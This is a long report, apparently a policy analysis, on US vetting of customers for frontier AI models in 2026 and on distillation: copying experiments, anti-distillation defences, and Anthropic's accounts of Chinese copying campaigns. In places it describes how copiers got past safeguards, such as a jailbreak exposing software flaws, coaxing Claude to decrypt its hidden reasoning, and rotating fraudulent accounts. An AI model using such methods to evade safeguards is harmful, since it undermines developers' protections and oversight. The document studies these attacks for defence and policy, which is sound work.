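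It isn't clear how much say officials had in choosing the customers. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, described roughly 20 customers as approved by the administration. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each name individually. Sending officials a list and waiting for objections may amount to approval in practice, but none of these accounts mentions a customer that the government turned down. OpenAI didn't name the customers, so outsiders couldn't infer the selection criteria from the list.

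### Whether an answer is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let BIS send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular export because the item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The ban applied even to a Canadian accountant, although the rule behind it concerns military intelligence in a few countries.

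Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two further breaks with past practice. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. And in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

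Distillation could have helped the government's case. If a customer can rebuild much of a model from its answers, selling the answers starts to look like exporting the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this argument with an analogy to ordinary software. Under the export rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code can count as an export. Giving them the object code, which the computer runs, does not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the mere possibility of distillation shouldn't turn access into an export either. This seems right as a reading of the rules, but the argument is weaker if distillation takes much less work.

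Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the directive exceeded the government's statutory powers. Lutnick withdrew the directive a week later, which gave Legion the practical result it wanted.

### Gold Eagle

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It is a clearing-house for software flaws. In its announcement, the White House (2026) described it as a way to collect vulnerability reports, prioritize them, and coordinate scanning and repairs across government and industry. The announcement contains nothing about approving customers for AI models.

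Three days later CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would do exactly that. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval from then on. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. CNBC had two unnamed sources for the claim that the administration was dictating access, but Quartz (2026) mentions only one for Gold Eagle's role.

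The June order gives some reason for doubt, because it sets up the clearing-house in section 2(d) and deals with trusted partners separately in section 3. But it puts the same three departments (Treasury, War and Homeland Security) in charge of both, so the officials who run Gold Eagle could well be the ones who discuss customer lists with developers. A source might describe that as Gold Eagle approving customers. It is well established that the government influenced who got models in June, but not that Gold Eagle has ever approved or refused anyone.

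### The objections

OpenAI complied with the government's request and criticised it in the same announcement. It wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI had a commercial reason to object, since it loses sales when it can't sell a model, but it was also publicly criticising a government with which it was still negotiating the release.

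Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and former security chief of Facebook, disputed that the action against Fable had a factual basis. After reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research, he told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed it had one, AsiaOne reported. This was his impression rather than a survey result, though Anthropic's tests point to the same conclusion. Mayer Brown's lawyers were more sympathetic to Commerce and thought the public record supported a finding of risk from foreign military intelligence, given the offensive capabilities reported for these models.

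Both could be right, since Mythos 5 may be dangerous in the hands of a foreign intelligence service even if the Amazon technique revealed nothing alarming about Fable. But in that case the danger existed before the launch, when by Anthropic's account the government was already helping to test Fable's safeguards, and the Amazon report doesn't explain why Lutnick had to act on 12 June.

Sacks, who now co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, worried about China. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote on the day the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model, adding that the rest of the world wouldn't play by American rules. He is right only if approval holds back American developers and their customers more than it holds back the Chinese laboratories that copy them. A 13-day preview can't have done much to shorten OpenAI's lead, but a permanent requirement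 with no deadline might, particularly if each new model had to wait for officials to agree on a list.

In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the British defence think tank, accepts that there are good arguments for giving different users different levels of access. Her main objection is that the US government set its threshold in secret, without published criteria for trusted partners or any recourse for those it leaves out. She contrasts this with the EU, where the AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, but under published articles of the AI Act. She also expects countries that fear a sudden cut-off to turn to open-weight or home-grown models.

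She also worries about bargaining power. Without a common standard, each developer negotiates with the government alone, and the government can penalize a developer for refusing. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, so the company was poorly placed to refuse a voluntary request. Kessler's testimony supports her concern. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's dissemination if they didn't follow the pathway in the June order.

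### Misuse or copying

The government's actions in June fit a concern about misuse much better than one about copying. The order covers models based on their cyber capabilities. The dispute over Fable was about a jailbreak that exposed software flaws, and Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the jailbreak. That classifier does nothing to stop distillation. When Fable returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access for testers, quick reports of jailbreaks and misuse, and computing power for joint research, among other things, but made no promises about distillation.

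The government was also concerned about copying. Trump listed protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries among the aims of the June order. In NSPM-11, a memorandum on military use of AI issued the same month, he told officials to work with willing companies to protect frontier models from adversaries who try to steal or replicate them, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. A ban on all foreign nationals would also cover Chinese copiers, and "dissemination", the word Kessler used, is broad enough to include copying. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, so nobody outside the government can rule out copying as a second motive. But the policy on copying that the administration set out in April didn't include customer approval.

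### Who approves customers in December 2026

The government's current role is hard to establish from public documents. On 4 August, officials went over the framework for vetting models before release with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), in Fortune, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details. An applicant who fails to get a model can't consult an unpublished framework to find out whether the developer or the government was responsible.

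The developers' published rules give the government a role only in reviews for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier. By late November OpenAI was no longer limiting its strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to a couple of dozen organisations, as it had with Sol in June. It isn't clear from the rules whether officials saw or approved a list of the earliest customers for Astra or the models that followed it. Separately, Commerce gave up the directive against Anthropic, but Kessler was still invoking the export powers behind it weeks later.

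### What a short suspension can show about copying

June was a poor natural experiment on copying, even though Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disappeared for everyone at once. Fable had already been public for three days, and a company copying its outputs lost at most 19 days before it came back. Anthropic's other models and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, so the company could switch to a slightly weaker model or spend the time training on outputs it already had. Even if it did neither, its next model would have come out less than three weeks late, which nobody outside the company could distinguish from an ordinary delay.

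A suspension also shuts out everyone, so it isn't vetting. The GPT-5.6 preview is a better test case, but it lasted only 13 days, and GPT-5.5 remained available then too.

The developers' logs could show more than release dates do. If accounts that Anthropic suspected of distillation moved to Opus 4.8 on 13 June and continued at the same rate, then losing the newest model made little difference to their operators. If the accounts became inactive and resumed with Fable on 1 July, their operators wanted the newest model, and withholding it for longer might have hindered them.

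## How much output a copier needs, according to experiments

The number of replies a copier needs depends on its goal. In two experiments from 2025, about a thousand well-chosen examples made a capable open-weight model strong at competition mathematics. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 800,000 to bring a model of the same size closer to its own flagship model. If vetting cut a copier's supply from 800,000 replies to 10,000, the copier couldn't repeat DeepSeek's project but could still repeat the two smaller experiments.

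### Why the text alone is enough

Given enough text, training on the tokens that the teacher picked aims at the same target as training on its full probabilities:

average of −log p_S(y) = −Σₐ p_T(a) log p_S(a)

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token, y is the token the teacher wrote, and the sum runs over every token a it could have written. The copier can compute the left side from text. The right side requires the teacher's probabilities and is smallest when the student's probabilities match them. If the teacher writes "hence" 70% of the time and "so" 30% of the time at some point in a proof, the developer can read those figures directly, but the copier has to infer them from many similar passages.

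The equation holds only if the copier gets the teacher's unaltered text. A developer can therefore interfere with copying by shortening or altering the text before sending it.

### A thousand examples or 800,000

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on reasoning and answers written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematical, and had Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted items and any question that the student or a smaller model could already solve, then selected 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

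The student's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school pupils, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made the model think for longer before answering. The teacher scored 60.0%, which is one more correct answer on the 30-question test.

An automated grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 copied answers correct, but the researchers kept the others because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process. The choice of questions mattered more. The student scored 36.7% when trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random. It scored 53.3% when trained on all 59,000, which is within the margin of error of its score with the selected 1,000.

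A copier who followed this recipe exactly would still need all 59,000 traces, because the researchers used the length of each trace to judge how hard the question was. But a copier can do most of the selection before querying the teacher. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems, used other models to find the hard ones and kept 817. After training on these, the same Qwen model scored 57.1% on the AIME. Some of the solutions came from human experts and others from several different models, so this wasn't pure copying. In a smaller test that was closer to pure copying, the researchers trained Qwen on solutions to 500 past AIME problems written by DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model. It scored 51.5%, about 16 points higher than when it was trained on easy problems.

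Scores from these two studies aren't directly comparable. Ye and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen model at 16.5% on the AIME, ten points below the figure in *s1*, partly because they averaged over 16 attempts at each question.

They also trained Qwen on OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of 114,000 examples with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. It has more than a hundred times as many examples as LIMO, but they were chosen less carefully. The OpenThoughts student averaged 58.3% over ten benchmarks, against 72.8% for the LIMO student and 49.9% for Qwen before training. The comparison favours LIMO, because most of the benchmarks were mathematical and OpenThoughts also covers science, coding and puzzles. Still, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, the OpenThoughts student did worse than Qwen had before training.

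The table shows some of the scores Muennighoff and colleagues gathered for models of various origins. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. Bespoke-32B is an open model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Teacher | Training examples | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without the longer thinking | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
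| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | Well over 800,000 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Training on 1,000 examples raised the AIME score by 23 points, and training on 800 times as many raised it by about 23 more. On MATH500, the first thousand examples produced nearly all the gain. These comparisons are rough because the teacher models and training methods also differed. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could be enough to match DeepSeek's student model.

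DeepSeek's student model scored within three points of its teacher on MATH500 but finished nine points behind on GPQA Diamond. One likely reason is that worked solutions can teach a method that applies to many problems, whereas each chemistry or biology fact must already be in the student or appear in the training text.

### A student has to know the subject already

Both research teams think small sets work because the student model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. A modern base model's training data contains trillions of tokens, including many worked solutions. On this view, a thousand long traces mostly teach the model to apply that training by working in steps, checking results and going back after a mistake.

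Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 examples. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat scored 10.0% on the AIME, compared with 57.1% for its successor, and about 60% on MATH500, compared with 94.8%. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference probably comes mainly from better pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from a very large amount of general text. A copier therefore depends heavily on its base model, and vetting can't stop it from using one it has trained itself or downloaded.

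In 2023 copying looked much less promising. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Human raters judged these models nearly as good as ChatGPT, but more thorough tests showed that the training had closed little of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied replies covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy. The researchers concluded that developers of open models would gain more from building better base models than from copying.

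Developers have since built those better base models, and copiers can now train on long reasoning traces as well as short answers. The poor result with Qwen1.5 suggests that the 2023 advice was sound. But the students in *s1* and *LIMO* solve problems they couldn't solve before, so the 2023 experiments aren't good evidence that copying yields only an imitation of style.

### Less output makes a worse student

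Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the effect of quantity much more systematically. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. In simplified form:

L_S = L_T + g · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens on which it learns from the teacher. The factor g depends on how strong the teacher is relative to the student. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. As D shrinks, B/D^β grows and the student gets worse, but the formula has no minimum D below which distillation fails altogether. If the same holds for copying through an API, the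 copy gets steadily worse as output is restricted further.

The fitted constants don't apply to copying a model through an API, because Busbridge and colleagues trained their students from scratch and let them learn from the teacher's full output probabilities. A copier normally starts with a trained base model and sees only the teacher's text.

Two of their other results could matter for vetting. Beyond a certain point, a stronger teacher produced a worse student, because the student couldn't follow it. A copier with a weak model may therefore lose very little by learning from last year's public model instead of the newest restricted one. They also found that distillation saved resources but didn't raise the limit of what a student could reach, since students trained on ordinary text without a teacher did at least as well once they had enough data and computing power. A rival with plenty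 of computing power could make up for some lost output by training for longer.

### Practice after copying

Reinforcement learning is one way to use that computing power. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This doesn't require a teacher, but the model can't learn from a problem it never solves.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for all but one of the models. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results, but the researchers had the resources to test this combination only on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

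Combining distillation with reinforcement learning works because a distilled model that fails a problem nine times may solve it on the tenth, and reinforcement learning can build on that success. A copier with enough computing power therefore only needs a model that sometimes solves problems it used to fail every time, even if it doesn't reliably match the teacher straight after distillation. Fewer or poorer examples may be enough for that.

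### Coding agents

Most of these experiments have used mathematics because the answers are easy to check. Many copiers want other abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum lists agentic coding among copiers' main targets. Agentic coding means carrying out a whole programming task in many steps with the help of tools.

A training example for an agent is longer and harder to collect than a solved equation. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), each example is a trajectory, which consists of a task description followed by each of the teacher's actions and its result, such as a file's contents or an error message. To collect trajectories, a copier has to give the teacher software to work on and normally has to send a new request for every step. At 30 steps per task, 10,000 trajectories would take 300,000 requests.

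Choosing coding trajectories carefully also seems to help. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) ranked them by how the agent worked, such as how quickly it found the bug and how focused its search was. Models trained on the top-ranked trajectories consistently did better than those trained on random or low-ranked ones. The paper compared ways to choose trajectories, so it doesn't establish how few a copier would need.

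According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of that document, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the copier obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the student model really improves at high-risk agentic tasks in coding, hacking or biology. The account gives no basis for the 10,000 figure, so it is better read as the company's judgement than as a measured minimum. It is much closer to the thousand examples in *s1* than to DeepSeek's 800,000.

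### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give customers the answer with a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. Anthropic also has a small model paraphrase some of what Fable 5 writes between tool calls, because those passages often contain reasoning too.

Anthropic tested these measures by training base models on transcripts from its own service. According to ai.rud.is, the measures clearly reduced the models' gains in agentic coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the measures as not yet highly robust against deliberate attempts to get round them.

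Javaheri and colleagues criticise this kind of test, including Anthropic's, because it measures the student straight after distillation, when a serious copier would go on to reinforcement learning. They included that step in their own test of three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They reconstructed approximate working from the models' summaries and answers, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on it. After reinforcement learning, this student did about as well as one trained on the full hidden traces, which the researchers had obtained for the Claude and GPT models. They told all three companies before publishing.

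In an earlier trial with an open-weight teacher, the student trained on reconstructed working was clearly behind after distillation, but the gap almost vanished after reinforcement learning. A developer who measured only after distillation would have concluded that summaries protected the model. The result holds for small students and mathematics. The researchers expect coding agents to be just as exposed because agents produce so much visible text as they work, but didn't test any. Until someone does, Anthropic's measurements are the better evidence about coding, at least for copiers who can't do much further training.

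Summaries also prevent honest customers from checking the full working behind an answer. The developer can't remove much more than it does now, because a customer who asks for a proof needs its steps. Training a student model to write proofs requires those steps too.

### Spoiling the text

Another approach is to send the full trace but make it bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the best-known method. As the teacher model generates text, the method uses a stand-in student model to estimate which plausible next tokens would most harm a student trained on them, and makes the teacher more likely to pick those tokens. In the original experiments, students trained on the altered traces did significantly worse than students trained on ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher.

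The protection may not last, however. Javaheri and colleagues tested the method at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. After reinforcement learning, the students that had learned from the two milder versions almost matched a student trained on clean text, and they did better than a student that hadn't copied at all. Only the strongest version did lasting damage to the student, but it also left the teacher too inaccurate to be of use to customers. The researchers think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. Their student had half a billion parameters and their teacher 1.5 billion, so a larger pair might behave differently.

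Antidistillation sampling can harm a model's explanations as well as its accuracy. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that the final answer can be right while the working is spoiled, for example by a switch to another language partway through the solution to an English question. This affects customers who rely on the explanation, though those who read only the answer won't notice. The paper proposes a successor that aims to keep the reasoning fluent. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) aims to alter only the few passages that matter most to a student model, so that the changes are harder to detect.

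*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) points out that nobody can tell whether any such defence works without first stating what the copier can do. A defence may defeat a hobbyist who trains once on the raw text but fail against a company that rewrites the text first and then trains for weeks. Restricting access is meant mainly to stop copiers like the company, but published tests of these defences have mostly assumed copiers like the hobbyist.

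### From small students to a frontier campaign

None of these experiments used a student model like the one a large Chinese laboratory would train. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had little training in long reasoning, so it had a lot to gain from its first thousand traces. A laboratory's current model has usually been through extensive reinforcement learning already. Its developers would want help with whatever it still can't do, and finding a thousand questions that only the newest American model can answer is harder than finding a thousand hard AIME problems. The laboratory could therefore need more output than the experiments suggest, or less if its model is so good that a few hints suffice.

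The experiments also covered only one skill or a few closely related ones, while a commercial model has to be good at hundreds. If each skill took a thousand well-chosen examples, a broad copy would need several hundred thousand, which is closer to DeepSeek's figure. That estimate assumes that training on one skill doesn't improve others. It probably does to some extent, since the *LIMO* student also improved on science questions after training on mathematics.

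The researchers also compared their student models with the same model before training. A better test of vetting would compare a rival's model with the one the rival would have built without the restricted outputs, using its own reinforcement learning, weaker public models and open-weight teachers. A laboratory could in principle run that test at a small scale. At frontier scale, it would mean training the model twice, and a company copying in secret would be unlikely to publish the result.

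### How 6.4 billion tokens divide

Suppose a copier wants 800,000 traces of 8,000 tokens each, or 6.4 billion tokens in total. That trace length is reasonable for hard problems, since the *s1* student used about 7,300 tokens of thinking per AIME question at one of its longer settings. If the copier collects the traces over 90 days, whether the volume looks suspicious depends on how many accounts share the work.

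| Accounts | Tokens per account | Traces per account | Traces per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.4 billion | 800,000 | About 8,900 |
| 50 | 128 million | 16,000 | About 180 |
| 20,000 | 320,000 | 40 | Fewer than one every two days |

A single account that sends 8,900 hard problems a day should be easy to notice, unless it belongs to a very large customer. If the problems are spread across 20,000 accounts, each account looks like an occasional user, and any volume limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop nearly everyone else. The campaigns that Anthropic has described involved over 16 million exchanges, twenty times as many replies as in this example, though many of those exchanges were presumably much shorter than 8,000 tokens.

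Identity checks make the bottom row of the table far more difficult, but the middle row is still feasible. About fifty organisations had Mythos Preview in April, and 180 long replies a day is modest for a software company whose staff use a coding agent. But it is hard to imagine fifty such companies all working for one copier, and fifty recruited individuals are more plausible.

Vetting could also help the developer detect distillation. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a developer is more likely to recognise distillation from a batch of related requests than from a single reply, but that related requests are hard to identify when they come from many accounts in different places. A developer that knows who owns each customer and who pays for its access has more information for linking those requests.

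A project the size of *s1* needs a thousand traces, or about 8 million tokens. One account could collect them over the same 90 days at 11 traces a day. An approved customer could generate that many during ordinary work, so the developer would have no reason to investigate the account.

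## What developers have measured on their own systems

The campaigns developers say they have caught were much larger than anything in these experiments. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges it had identified to three Chinese companies: over 150,000 to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. The 24,000 accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each.

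Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so these accounts already broke its rule about who could be a customer. The companies got access through proxy resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Restricting who may buy evidently does little unless the seller also checks customers' identities.

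Request totals are a poor measure of what each company gained. DeepSeek sent only about 1% of the requests, but it used some to have Claude grade answers against a scoring guide and others to have it write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, most distillation is fairly benign. A lab uses a strong model to clean and refine data it already has, generating many tokens to get a few good ones. But a lab without its own training pipeline for a skill can gain a lot from a small amount of copied data.

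Anthropic attributed the campaigns by comparing network addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata (the information sent with a request besides its text). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and were active at coordinated times, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to particular researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also checked the timing against the company's public product plans. Such evidence can identify a company quite reliably, but Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6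 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax clearly valued the newest model, which is some reason to think that withholding such a model would hurt a copier. But MiniMax kept more than half its traffic on older models, so they were still good enough for much of the work.

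Google and OpenAI published their own evidence the same month. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* says OpenAI reported that Chinese actors were trying to recreate the whole model-training process. Google described distillation attacks in a threat tracker. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete with one another, so their agreement makes the claims somewhat more credible, but all three would benefit from government action against Chinese rivals. Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on chips. In a commentary first published by Lawfare, Sokhansanj notes that Anthropic also released a policy paper on competition with China in May, while Trump was visiting the country, and that the paper featured distillation attacks. He wants policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models further.

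### From 16 million to 190 million

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Fraudulent accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
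| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than ten times February's total. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and Anthropic counted over different periods, but copying evidently continued on a very large scale after the February disclosure. By then Anthropic had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The abuse of the security research route is awkward for restricted access, because security researchers are the customers that the cyber programmes are supposed to admit.

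At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 per account. A busy coding agent can plausibly make that many requests in a day, and at that rate fifty approved customers would send almost 4 million in 90 days. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool. Identity checks would have made that second pool harder to assemble.

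Moonshot's requests would have been hard to recognise from their content, because many were questions that real customers had sent to Kimi. Moonshot forwarded these to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In ten days it forwarded almost 300,000 requests, or five or six per account per day. A filter designed to detect thousands of near-identical prompts would probably miss them.

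Zhipu's traffic fits the account in Interconnects. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over 3 million exchanges from ten days in June. Zhipu used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already copied, so there were fewer new training examples than exchanges.

### No sign of copying from Mythos

All the distillation campaigns Anthropic found targeted models that anyone could buy. It had observed no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it supplied only to approved customers. This is the most direct evidence in these disclosures that restricted access keeps copiers out, but it applies mainly to Mythos Preview, because Fable 5 left copiers little reason to target Mythos 5.

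Alibaba, the largest copier Anthropic has measured, was collecting reasoning from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 for part of the time before Fable 5 came out. Both models are much weaker than Mythos Preview. Alibaba would presumably have preferred Mythos Preview if it could have got access, given how fast MiniMax had moved to a new public model.

However, Anthropic can observe an attempt only if it takes place on Anthropic's systems and looks like one. If an approved customer sold its saved replies, Anthropic would see only that customer's ordinary use. There is already a market for such material. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic also reported its finding in September, before the October tiers opened Mythos to individual applicants, so the finding covers a much smaller and more carefully chosen group of customers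 than the programme has now.

Anthropic also described how Zhipu, before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, a public model. Zhipu eventually gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards were spoiling its attacks. Its employees switched to another American company's leading model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Fable's safeguards applied to its ordinary users, so they worked without Anthropic having to identify Zhipu, but they did not stop Zhipu from getting training material elsewhere.

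### One measurement, reported two ways

On 12 October, Anthropic cited early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, quotes the same post as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The two figures describe the same result, since a tenfold fall is a 90% cut and a hundredfold fall is a 99% cut.

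The measured drop was therefore in the amount of reasoning extracted. The figure doesn't cover finished answers, code or grades, which copiers also use. Javaheri and colleagues' experiments suggest that a copier with enough computing power can also make up for some of the lost reasoning, at least in mathematics.

A 90% cut to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would leave about 15 million, and a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million. Even 1.5 million is nearly twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its own student model. The comparison is rough, because not every exchange yielded a reasoning trace, but it shows that even a 99% reduction, which can be a great success for the developer, can leave a very large copier with enough for a serious project.

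KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody outside Anthropic has audited the result. The measurement also depends on Anthropic's ability to recognise copiers. If some of them switched to methods that Anthropic doesn't recognise, their tokens were no longer counted and the reported fall is too large. If Anthropic got better at spotting copiers over the same period, the true fall was larger than reported.

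The count also covers only Anthropic's platform. IBTimes UK, citing a report in The Information based on unnamed sources, says the new restrictions pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model. No public technical records confirm this. On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and it attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot. The campaign dated back to July, so Anthropic's late-August changes can't have started it, though they may have made it larger.

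### Three lines of defence

Anthropic's first defence controls where its models' reasoning can go. When a customer's software talks to Claude through the API, it sends back the earlier messages and Claude's earlier reasoning with each new request. Anthropic supplies this reasoning only in encrypted form, so that Claude can use it but the customer can't read it. Copiers found they could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and write it out by changing the rest of the conversation.

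Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how the company now restricts the reuse of its models' encrypted reasoning. The API checks that the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the API returns an error or, if the customer chooses, removes the reasoning and continues without it. Anthropic also stops older models with weaker safeguards from reading the reasoning of newer ones. On several recent models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it again. A banned copier can therefore no longer easily carry saved reasoning over to a replacement account.

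The second line of defence is a classifier that detects attempts to extract reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes it as a two-stage system. In most systems of this kind, a filter that uses little compute screens everything, and a slower, more accurate one examines whatever looks suspicious. KultureGeek reported that Anthropic had people inside and outside the company try to get past the classifier, then fixed the weaknesses they found. Anthropic considers it roughly as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

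The third line is bans, usage caps and charges. Anthropic looks for accounts in the same campaign by comparing the wording of their requests, how they pay and how regularly they send requests. It says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September it has also charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers. Previously, a copier could try thousands of ways to extract reasoning without paying for the failed attempts.

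### How much depends on knowing the customer

Very little of this requires Anthropic to know who a customer is. The classifier examines what the user is requesting, and the check on encrypted reasoning examines whether the conversation has changed. Anthropic bans accounts partly because of links between them, but it can see that 500 accounts pay and behave alike without identifying any of their owners.

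On Fable 5.1 and three other recent models, Anthropic by default applies its check on encrypted reasoning only to accounts opened since 31 August, because it found the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Anthropic can learn much less about a customer from an account's age than from a passport or business registration. Someone with a key stolen from an older account could also avoid the check, and copiers' proxy services often rely on credentials taken from legitimate companies.

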